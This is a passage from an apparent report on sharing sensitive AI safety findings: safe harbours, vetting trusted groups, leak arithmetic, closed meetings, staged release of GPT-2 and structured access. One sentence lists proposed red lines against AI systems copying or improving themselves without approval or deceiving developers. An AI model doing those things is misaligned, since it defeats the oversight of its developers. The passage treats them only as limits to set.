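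The same paper mainly proposes a safe harbour, which would protect researchers based on their conduct rather than their identity. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their public models in good faith, and to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. Researchers would have to follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, usually waiting 90 days before publishing the details. Companies could not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. More than 200 researchers supported the idea in an open letter in March 2024, which also asked for direct channels for reporting flaws. One supporter, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, complained in ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* that outsiders could have an effect only through "gotcha" moments that embarrassed a company. OpenAI widened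 its existing protection after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A safe harbour directly addresses researchers' fear of lawsuits and account penalties, but only for research on models that people can already use.

Independent funding would help people who lack standing. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend publicly funded computing power for academics, especially for research on safety and on how models work. Anthropic pays Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, directly, but says that in the long run the money should come from governments or a pooled fund. But whoever ran such a fund could favour the same small circle that Transformer describes.

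Money does less to relieve an evaluator's fear of losing access. METR had about $71 million in funding commitments by August 2026 and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, yet worry about future access influenced how it wrote that report. An evaluator in that position needs a right of access that the company cannot withdraw after a critical report, and no company has to grant one under voluntary agreements.

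## How trusted groups choose members, and how large they can grow

Disagreements about selective sharing are partly about facts. People dispute whether anyone can reliably choose trustworthy recipients, whether closed meetings achieve much, whether access on request works, and whether secrets about AI last long enough to matter. The choice of recipients comes first, and it includes how many to choose, because even a carefully chosen group can grow too large to keep a secret.

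### Ways of choosing members

A good member keeps findings confidential, understands them well enough to be useful, and has no strong reason to misuse them. No single test covers all three qualities.

Small research groups choose members mostly through personal acquaintance. Someone who has worked with a colleague for years has seen whether she keeps secrets when sharing them would make her look important, which is better evidence of discretion than any document. But he knows only about the leaks he heard about, and friends may miss the same mistakes.

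A stranger's record of keeping secrets is hard to check because she can't describe the secrets without revealing them. *Can you keep this confidential*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a listener raised this problem after a talk by Raemon. Another participant suggested judging people by how they handle small secrets, since outsiders never hear about the large ones that someone has kept. This test would catch a habitual gossip but not a spy, who would keep small secrets in order to hear bigger ones.

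Vouching lets a group admit people it doesn't know on the word of someone who knows them. Makers of Linux operating systems use it for linux-distros, a private mailing list where they warn one another about security flaws before publication. Openwall (2017), the project behind the list, requires a new team to have someone vouch for at least one of its people. The voucher must be a current list member, or someone outside the team who has been active for years on a related public list. The newcomer can then vouch for teammates, so several people may get in even though only one of them is known to anyone outside the team. Applicants must also take on some of the list's work, and they apply on a public mailing list, where anyone can question them. A group that hides its membership, as Conjecture's secret projects do, can't open its applicants to public questioning.

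A research record shows whether someone could find a flaw in a method or build on it, but shows little about whether they would keep it confidential. A long list of papers may even suggest a habit of publishing.

A group can infer something about an applicant's incentives from where she works. In the earlier example of the false test reports, a university researcher couldn't do much with the stronger training method, while an engineer at a rival company could. But people change jobs, and the university researcher might join the rival a year later.

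A signed agreement lets the holder of a finding sue someone who reveals it. This deters deliberate leaks more than careless ones, and a lawsuit draws attention to the secret. The agreement may be more useful for settling what the member has promised. Raemon found that people mean very different things by keeping a secret. Some would hide that it exists, while others would only keep it from one particular person. By default, Raemon makes a modest effort to ensure that each person who hears a secret passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. Under that rule, a member could tell a friend about a dangerous training method and sincerely believe she had kept her word.

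A public pledge, such as the one Soares proposed for his network, can cover how members use a finding as well as whom they tell. It puts the signer's reputation at stake, but outsiders would struggle to notice if a company quietly broke it. Conjecture relied mainly on reputation to enforce secrecy between organisations, and thought this was enough because alignment was a small field. Reputation would probably work less well among thousands of strangers.

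Identity checks confirm that an applicant is who she claims to be. This matters online, where a spy might pose as a well-known researcher. It also makes the other methods more reliable, since a research record doesn't help a group judge an applicant if it belongs to somebody else. But confirming someone's identity doesn't show what she will do.

For a security clearance, government investigators check someone's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and often interview people who know them. Investigators can learn much more than a private group could, and anyone who reveals classified information may go to prison. But clearances can take months, governments give them mostly to their own citizens, and investigators don't test whether someone understands AI. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013. He believed the public ought to know, and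 checks of finances and foreign contacts are poorly suited to detecting that motive.

Combining several of these methods would make sense, but there seems to be no study of which ones best predict whether AI researchers will keep a secret. General research on secrets doesn't help much either. According to *Secrets and Misperceptions*, the limited work on personal secrets mostly examines how people reveal their own. A trusted group needs to know how people handle other people's secrets.

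### Removing a member

A group can remove a member by closing her accounts, changing shared passwords, asking her to delete her files and sending her nothing new. This protects future findings, but she still remembers the old ones. When Conjecture makes a private project secret, it keeps a separate list of people who know about the project but no longer work on it.

Former members still count towards the size of the group. If a group of ten replaces three members every year, 25 people will know its earliest findings after five years. Someone expelled for carelessness may also become angry, and the group can no longer threaten to expel her. The group might do better to move her to less sensitive work instead, while she still wants to stay on good terms.

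### The arithmetic of secrecy

If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the chance that they all keep it is *p*ⁿ. Conjecture used this calculation to argue against telling its whole staff everything. With 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%.

The same formula gives the largest group with at least a 90% chance of keeping a secret. This requires *p*ⁿ ≥ 0.9, so *n* can be at most log 0.9 ÷ log *p*. The limit is ten people if *p* = 99% (the formula gives 10.5) and two if *p* = 95% (just over 2).

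| Reliability of each person | Chance that 30 people keep the secret | Largest group with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 105 |
| 99% | 74% | 10 |
| 95% | 21% | 2 |
| 90% | 4% | 1 |

A small difference in reliability therefore matters a lot, but a group can't measure it. To tell someone who keeps 95% of secrets from someone who keeps 99%, the group would have to watch each of them handle about a hundred secrets.

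The Noisy Channel's *The secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (2010) applied the same arithmetic to technology companies. If 20,000 employees are each about 99.98% reliable, almost every secret they all know will get out. At the same reliability, the chance of a leak is under 20% in a company of 900 and about 2% in a company of 90. The post also argued that each person in a larger organisation is more likely to leak, because they have less at stake in its success and because hiring standards slip as it grows. If so, the formula underestimates the risk of leaks in large groups.

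Telling fewer people also has drawbacks. Employees may feel distrusted, and those who hear a secret as a rumour may feel less responsible for protecting it than if someone had confided in them.

### Where the simple model misleads

Using one value of *p* for everyone ignores differences between members. Suppose 29 people each have a 99.9% chance of keeping quiet and one gossip has a 50% chance. The group then has about a 49% chance of keeping its secret. Halving the group to 15 people barely helps if the gossip stays, while removing only the gossip raises the chance to 97%. So a group that can identify its least reliable member gains more from removing that person than from a strict limit on size.

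Members' failures also aren't independent. If 30 people keep their notes on one server and the only danger is that someone breaks into it, the risk is that of one break-in, however many people use the server, so *p*ⁿ overstates the danger. It understates it if people affect one another, for instance when a dispute with management makes several of them want to talk at once.

Being in a secret group can tempt people to talk. *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* (Bergman, 2026) examines a Swedish web forum where people had spent more than 16 years discussing a supposed secret government bunker. Some participants gained standing by hinting that they knew where it was but refusing to say. An AI researcher might drop similar hints about her work without thinking of them as leaks. Bergman also cites earlier research which found that saying "don't tell anyone" made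 listeners more likely to pass information on, because the information sounded more valuable.

Even a group of discreet, well-meaning people can leak. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Each member judges the value of publishing with some error, and a single member who badly overestimates it is enough to cause a leak. In one version of the paper's model, publication would do harm and each member has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. With four members, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is already about 50%.

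Checking members' motives doesn't solve this problem, since everyone in the model wants to do good. Members could instead promise to accept the group's decision, or to act alone only if the case for acting seems much stronger than they would normally require. Bostrom and colleagues show that this extra caution should increase with the number of people who could act. But if every member must approve a release, as at Conjecture, one person who overestimates the danger can keep a useful finding secret.

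The simple model also leaves out how long the secret has to last. If ten people are each 99% reliable per year, they have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for one year but only a 61% chance of keeping it for five. For a 90% chance over five years, the group could have only two members. Openwall allows at most 14 days of secrecy on its private lists, and about 270 equally reliable people would have a 90% chance of keeping a secret that long. A group that shares urgent security warnings can therefore be much larger than one that protects a training method for years.

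Dividing the information limits the damage from a leak. If 30 people who are each 99% reliable all know three secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 74%, and one careless person can reveal all three. Splitting them into three teams of ten, with one secret per team, leaves that chance unchanged but means that one careless person can reveal only one secret. The Linux list divides information too. Openwall wants flaws that affect only Linux discussed on a sub-list, so that makers of other operating systems don't hear about them unnecessarily.

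In 2015 one participant in a discussion about the Linux list suggested going further and telling all members that a serious flaw exists, but giving the details only to those who ask directly. Henderson (2015) asked in reply whether private lists would then be needed at all. This approach suits software flaws better than AI methods, because knowing only that a method works may be enough for a rival to find it. Dividing information among members also makes errors harder to find. A reviewer who sees one part of a training method may miss a fault in how the parts work together, and a coordinator who sees everything remains a single point of failure.

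### Grimes's estimate from real secrets

The reliability figures in these calculations are assumptions. Grimes (2016) tried to estimate them from history in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He built a model that includes time because he wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed.

In Grimes's model, *p* is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year. If *N* people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats φ as a steady rate, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−φt). He estimated *p* from three scandals by assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

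| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance that one person exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA mass surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld syphilis treatment from Black men | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or 1,257 for ten, with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. With the FBI estimate, the same formula gives a limit of only 42 people for five years and 21 for ten.

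Readers soon found a mistake in the mathematics. Grimes had also modelled one-off events whose participants gradually die, and his graphs showed the total chance of exposure falling as they died. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal article, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The formula had applied the low risk from the few remaining survivors to all the earlier years.

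Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time as the group shrinks. In the corrected model, a one-off event with 1,328 participants, aged 40 on average, reaches a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people. The corrected model still assumes that participants can't expose the secret after they die, but Robbins (2017) notes in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that people do find lost papers in attics.

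Robbins's more damaging criticism was that Grimes had three cases and largely guessed how many people were involved. For the surveillance programme, he counted the NSA's entire staff, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens knew about it. If 300 knew, each was about a hundred times more likely to expose it than Grimes estimated, and the five-year limit falls from about 2,500 people to 25.

Grimes overestimated the numbers on purpose, to give conspiracies every advantage and show that they would fail anyway. That is a fair way to argue against claims of a faked moon landing, but a group that wants to stay safe should do the opposite and assume that its members are less reliable than they look. On the other hand, Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Those that never did would suggest that people are more reliable, and he acknowledged that leaving them out might bias his estimate.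 The journal's editor defended the work by arguing that three estimates were better than none. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) extended the corrected model to groups that grow but still relied on his 2016 estimate.

Grimes's risk estimates are far lower than Conjecture's. For 30 people, his highest estimate gives a 0.7% chance of exposure in a year, while Conjecture's most favourable assumption gives a 26% chance of a leak, with no time limit. This is partly because Grimes counted only revelations that made a scandal public, whereas an AI group fails as soon as one member tells a friend at a rival company, even if the public never hears about it. The scandals he studied also involved serious wrongdoing, which gives insiders a stronger reason to speak out than a new training method would. An AI group can't use either set of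 figures to work out how many members it can safely have.

### When another member is worth the risk

Each new member makes a leak more likely but may also catch a mistake. Suppose a team shows a finding to *n* reviewers, who each independently keep it secret with probability *p* and notice a serious flaw with probability *q*. Adding one more reviewer raises the chance of a leak by *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), the probability that she leaks the finding and none of the others do. It raises the chance of catching the flaw by *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ, the probability that she notices it and all the others miss it.

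If *q* is 30%, as in the earlier example of five independent reviewers, a sixth reviewer reduces the chance that they all miss the flaw from 17% to 12%. If she is 99% reliable, she adds slightly less than one percentage point to the risk of a leak, so she is worth including unless a leak would do more than about five times as much harm as missing the flaw. An eleventh reviewer would add slightly more to the risk of a leak than to the chance of catching the flaw.

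The best number of reviewers depends on how bad a leak would be compared with missing a flaw, and on how likely it is that there is a flaw.

| Harm from a leak, compared with missing the flaw | Best number of reviewers if each is 99% reliable | If each is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 8 | 4 |
| Ten times as much | 4 | 0 |

These numbers are for reviewers who think independently. If reviewers think alike, the best group is smaller. The formula also leaves out the value members add by doing some of the work, such as repeating an experiment or repairing an affected product. Some warnings are useless unless they reach the person who can make the repair.

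The added risk from each new member shrinks as the group grows, because a leak is already more likely without them. With 30 people who are each 95% reliable, a 31st adds only about one percentage point to the chance of a leak, while the first person told adds five. This isn't a good reason to keep adding people, because a group of 30 already has a 79% chance of a leak and should prepare for the finding to become public.

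The formula covers only the harm from members who leak research. An engineer at a rival company might be good at finding flaws and tell no one outside her company about the method, but she could still use it to build a stronger model.

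## What invitation-only meetings achieve

AI researchers often meet by invitation only, hoping that people will say things they would not say in public. Such meetings have produced open letters, statements of principle and research agendas. It is much less clear that anyone has used one to share a dangerous technical finding, and the usual rule for private meetings would do little to keep such a finding secret.

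### The Chatham House Rule

The Chatham House Rule is named after the London home of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, which introduced it in 1927. It can cover all or part of a meeting. Under its current wording, participants are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or any other participant.

A guest can therefore publish an argument she heard as long as nobody can tell who made it. For a symposium in 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross encouraged guests to tweet what speakers said, provided they did not identify anyone, directly or indirectly. Hiding who spoke is difficult in AI, where a result may come from an experiment that only one company in the room could afford, so repeating the result more or less identifies the speaker.

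The Rule protects the speaker but not the finding, so it helps an engineer who wants to criticise her employer's safety tests. It would not help the team in the earlier example of the false test reports. If they described their training method at such a meeting, a rival's engineer could use it the next day without breaking the Rule.

Investors have had a similar opportunity. Wikipedia's *Chatham House Rule* includes a case from May 2015, when a European Central Bank board member told a private audience in London, under the Rule, that the bank would briefly speed up its bond purchases. The bank published his speech only the next morning, and the news moved markets. The Rule would not have stopped a guest from trading overnight.

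Some organisers use stricter terms. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, also forbids guests to say that they got the information at the meeting. Chatham House sometimes holds events off the record instead, and its *Code of conduct* defines this to mean that nobody may use the information for publication.

| Terms | May guests publish what they heard? | May they name the speaker? | May they act on it privately? |
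|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| ICDS wording | Yes, without mentioning the meeting | No | Yes |
| Off the record | No | No | The definition does not forbid it |

An organiser can add a rule against taking notes, so that nobody leaves with a document that a thief could steal or a court could demand. But guests then have to rely on memory, which is unreliable for technical results, and they can't easily settle a later dispute about what somebody said. The rule also doesn't stop guests from privately using what they learn. To prevent that, they would have to agree on what they may do with the information, as the Frontier Model Forum's members have.

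The Rule is also hard to enforce. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks it or stop inviting a guest who does, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at other organisations' events. *The Chatham House Rule* (Royal Institute of International Affairs, 2001) says that where there are no penalties, the Rule depends on people regarding it as morally binding. Chatham House advises organisers to read the Rule out in full or send it to everyone beforehand, and to put in writing which parts of the meeting it covers. It also warns that the Rule is not meant to conflict with competition law, so rival AI companies can't use it to discuss things that antitrust law forbids.

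### The 1975 model

The organiser of a closed meeting usually picks the guests and the agenda. A sponsor pays, guests may get papers to read in advance, and a smaller group writes something for the public afterwards. Biologists did all this for the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which AI researchers often treat as a model.

The biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter in three scientific journals. It asked researchers to voluntarily pause two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and linking the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The letter also called for a meeting. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*,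 three working groups then made a preliminary assessment of the hazards, which gave the guests a starting point.

The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), and the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation funded it, according to the academy's programme. The guests discussed the hazards for four days and voted on a draft statement, which the organisers rewrote afterwards to reflect the votes and written comments. Almost everyone agreed that each experiment needed physical and biological barriers to keep altered organisms from escaping. The conference led to the US National Institutes of Health's safety guidelines of 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

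The organisers also admitted more than a dozen journalists, on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The scientists could change their minds during the week without seeing it reported the next day, and the public later got accounts from people who had not organised the event. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting "contentious and grueling", so the reporters' presence evidently did not stop the scientists from disagreeing.

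Asilomar is a better model for making rules than for sharing secrets, because the scientists had announced the danger in journals seven months before they met to decide what to do about it.

### Closed meetings on AI

AI researchers have copied parts of this model, though they have often kept journalists out.

| Meeting | Who took part | Terms | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | AI researchers, company leaders and others | Chatham House Rule, no press | An open letter and a list of research priorities |
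| Asilomar, January 2017 | More than 100 researchers and others | By invitation; organisers later posted videos of many sessions | 23 principles for AI |
| Oxford, February 2017 | 36 listed participants | Chatham House Rule | The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Senior scientists from China and the West, among others | By invitation | A signed statement on "red lines" |
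| Singapore, April 2025 | More than 100 people from 11 countries | By invitation | A list of priorities for safety research |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai, July 2025 | Senior scientists from China and the West, among others | By invitation | A signed statement on keeping AI under human control |
| White House, August 2026 | Officials and AI companies | Closed | None; officials kept the framework they discussed secret |

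The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, organised the Puerto Rico meeting and the 2017 meeting at Asilomar. Soon after the first, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on making AI safe. At the second, the institute kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it. One of those principles is that competing teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. This threshold made the list more credible as a consensus, but it also removed the proposals on which people disagreed, and readers might have learned more from those.

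Brundage and colleagues describe the Oxford workshop in unusual detail. Three university centres organised it, and two of them, one in Oxford and one in Cambridge, supplied the chairs. Experts gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics on the first morning. Small groups then discussed possible attacks and defences. Some participants met again on the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. The chairs and their co-authors sent a draft report to everyone who had attended and to other experts before publishing it.

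The Oxford report uses the Rule as its inventors intended. For example, it says that participants were very sceptical about mathematically proving that an AI system is safe, without saying who the sceptics were. It also lists everyone who came, which the Rule would not normally allow, so the participants presumably agreed to it. Eleven of the 36 had links to the two centres that supplied the co-chairs. Seven worked for OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. The organisers invited people from well outside their own circle, but people who weren't there can't tell how much any of them contributed.

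The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists whose governments are rivals and who have few other chances to discuss safety at length. At the Beijing meeting, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its developers, among other limits. At the Shanghai meeting, they asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, and to require developers to show that their systems are safe. A scientist who signs such a statement takes some political risk, so the signatures have some value even if no government acts on the proposals.

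All of these meetings except the one at the White House produced a public document, and none of those documents describes participants passing a sensitive technical finding to someone who could act on it. Such exchanges may have happened informally, but the public record supports closed meetings mainly as a way to agree on priorities.

### Whether privacy makes people candid

Hosts of private meetings say that people speak more freely when nobody can quote them. The Royal Institute of International Affairs made this claim in 2001, and *Chatham House Rule*, guidance from the American research institute RFF, makes a similar one. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely at their closed retreats. But hosts and willing guests are not neutral judges, and they rarely have a similar open meeting to compare with the private one.

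An accident at the US Federal Reserve allowed a better test. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has 19 members and meets eight times a year. Staff recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993 most members discovered that the staff had kept written transcripts since the 1970s. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members could expect everything they said from then on to become public after five years.

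Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, told Congress that year that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing transcripts from the four years before the discovery with those from the four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program that sorts words into topics according to which ones tend to occur together, and estimated how much of each member's speech concerned each topic. This let them measure whether members stuck to a few subjects and talked about the same things as their colleagues.

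In the first part of each meeting, members described the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others reacted. After 1993, the average member used 30% more words in this second part but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so members seem to have moved from conversation to speeches.

These averages could mislead, however. The economy changed, President Clinton appointed more academic economists, and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore asked whether newcomers changed more than veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from their reputations, so the prospect of publication should affect them more. The researchers estimated

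*y* = α + δ + η*E* + φ(*T* × *E*) + ε

where *y* is a measure such as the number of questions a member asks at a meeting. α captures the member's usual habits, δ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. *E* is the member's years of experience at the Fed, η is the ordinary effect of experience, and *T* is 1 after the discovery and 0 before it. The important term is φ, which measures how much the effect of an extra year's experience changed. For numbers in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years' experience, a newcomer therefore added about four more numbers per meeting, roughly half the earlier average of eight.

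| How newcomers changed, compared with colleagues who had 20 more years' experience | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear change | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7% | +5.5% |
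| Estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Publication had good and bad effects. Newcomers apparently prepared better, since they brought more data and raised a wider range of subjects when discussing the economy. But in the unscripted discussion they asked fewer questions and stayed closer to what others were saying. None of these patterns appeared clearly when the researchers pretended the change had happened in October 1990, which makes it less likely that newcomers were already changing for some other reason.

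The evidence on open disagreement is weaker than the evidence on questions. The study used a computer estimate of how likely each member was to dissent. When the researchers instead used another economist's record, made by reading the transcripts, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how often other members later took up the topics a member had raised. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That conclusion is reasonable, but a newcomer can change what a committee discusses without improving its decisions, and the researchers don't claim that interest rates were set better after 1993.

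Privacy probably encourages people to ask questions and think aloud, but it may also let them arrive unprepared. Organisers can get some of the candour and some of the preparation by dividing a meeting. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debate freely on one day and read prepared positions on another, and in 2015 the committee agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. The organisers of an AI meeting could similarly publish the prepared evidence and keep the discussion of it private.

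The Fed study compares private meetings with meetings where everyone's words were later published under their names. It doesn't test the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said without identifying who said it. If members held back because they feared for their reputations, the Rule should preserve most of the candour. It would preserve much less if they were afraid of revealing the information itself, as an AI company would be.

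Privacy also protects people only from those outside the room. Years before anyone expected transcripts to come out, a former head of one of the Fed's regional banks said that a young colleague with a career to think of would oppose the governors more moderately. At a closed AI meeting, a junior researcher may be sitting opposite the person who funds her work or might hire her next year. The Rule does not protect her from that person, and an anonymous vote or unsigned written questions would help her more.

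### What outsiders can't learn

Even good records of a meeting don't show which decisions it changed. Ten of the Oxford report's 26 authors are not on the list of participants, and research for the report continued after the workshop, so some of its ideas may have come from elsewhere. Musk had warned publicly about AI before the Puerto Rico meeting and might have given the money anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety policies covering some of the dangers in the Beijing statement before the scientists met. The 1975 conference's influence is easier to trace because a government agency turned its conclusions into guidelines, but officials could have written some guidelines without it.

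Organisers could reduce this uncertainty by asking guests to write down their views before and after a meeting and publishing the totals without names. If a third of the guests changed their minds about whether to publish a certain kind of research, outsiders would know that the discussion had some effect, though not whether the guests had good reasons for changing their minds.

It is harder still to find out what absent people would have said. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, examines some notable absences from the 1975 conference, including that of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Cobb thinks Meselson would have deepened the discussion, especially of the danger that someone might use the new methods to make such weapons. That is plausible, since the organisers were mainly concerned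 with accidents. But the guidelines might not have changed, because the other guests might have decided that weapons were a matter for governments.

People can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the organisers' preferences. The organisers of the 1975 conference invited the immunologist Niels Jerne to join their committee, but he took no part, and Cobb could not establish why. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had no comment when Berg asked him in 1971 about a controversial experiment. A guest list doesn't show who declined, so organisers could publish the number of refusals and the fields of those who refused, without embarrassing anyone.

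## Whether access on request works

Access on request lets useful critics unknown to the holder of a finding ask for the withheld code, data or method, whereas the organiser of a closed meeting can only invite critics she has thought of. But the arrangement does little good if requests go unanswered, and it does harm if the check on requesters lets the wrong people through.

### From application to expiry

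Schemes differ in detail, but a full one has six steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The applicant says who she is, where she works, what she wants and why | The holder sets the rules on who may apply |
| Check | Reviewers confirm her identity and judge whether her purpose requires the material | The holder, a committee or an outside body |
| Agreement | She, and often her employer, signs terms on use, storage and publication | The holder drafts the terms, and the employer may negotiate |
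| Delivery | She receives a copy, or uses the material on the holder's computers | The holder |
| Audit | She reports on her work, and the holder may inspect records or read her paper before publication | The holder |
| End of access | Her permission expires or the holder withdraws it, and she deletes any copies | The holder, or either side if the agreement allows |

The holder can either give the applicant a copy of the material or supervise her use of it. With her own copy, she can work as she likes, but when her access ends the holder has to take her word that she has deleted it. Supervised use leaves records that the holder can inspect, but it also shows the holder what she is looking for, which a critic may not want to reveal until she has finished.

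An applicant who is turned down may have no independent body to appeal to. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to a large collection of human genetic data. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a rejected applicant gets a comment from the committee and can revise and resubmit the request. This helps if the applicant sent the wrong form, but not if the committee distrusts the applicant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a new AI model, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. A similar board could hear the appeals that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

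### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was the first large trial of such access in AI. It is history now, since the model is tiny by current standards, but OpenAI documented it unusually well. The company published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and meanwhile let a few outside researchers study the larger ones. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the stages. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

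| 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text |

OpenAI made agreements with four institutions, including Cornell University, where researchers tested whether people believed fake news written by the model. They picked the most readable samples from each model size. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models around 75% of the time, about the same as real *New York Times* articles. In a second experiment, which used samples that were not hand-picked, the two largest models differed less from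 each other than the 355-million and 774-million models did. These results were useful before the last release because they suggested that the largest model would add little to what forgers already had.

A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The copies produced text fairly consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector became much worse at recognising it. The University of Oregon studied GPT-2's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical tests could still detect the model's text after further training.

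The agreement let partners use the model only for approved research. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and share any paper with it 30 days before submission to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds, but it decided what was unsafe. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Only the partner's liability was unlimited, which might deter a small university.

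Other people replicated GPT-2 without waiting for permission. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich and later the head of Conjecture, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The two Brown students published theirs in August, three months before OpenAI released its largest model. OpenAI acknowledged that determined people could reproduce the rest because the smaller models and a description were already public.

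In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "minimal evidence of planned misuse". Its staff had watched public forums and found some talk of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI also found the agreements slow to negotiate and decided that no standard form would suit every case. It suggested vetting people once for several models, and warned that each additional partner made a leak more likely. It also mostly could not find out how far other teams' replications had got, although its own decision depended on that.

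None of this shows that the delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared, and nobody can compare the staged release with an immediate one. The case that the partnerships succeeded is stronger, since at least two produced evidence that OpenAI could use within nine months. But four institutions are too few to show how well the system would work with hundreds of applicants.

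### Lending the tool and keeping the recipe

Once OpenAI had published a version of GPT-2, anyone could alter it and pass it on. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, therefore classes the episode as selective disclosure of information. He prefers structured access, which withholds the means to copy or modify the system. His early example is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI kept it on its own computers, and approved users sent it text over the internet. OpenAI could forbid some uses, watch for violations and end users' access.

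Shevlane says the developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. They achieve little without modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around those limits, for instance by retraining the model or training a copy on its answers.

This suits software because a model is both a file and a working tool, so its owner can let others use the tool without giving them the file. A written method can't be split like that. Anyone who knows enough to use it for good also knows enough to use it for harm, and anyone who knows less can't use it at all. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive answers. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text until they found substitute code online, which gave them full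 use of the model.

A model is hard to control once people have copies. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but copies spread beyond them.

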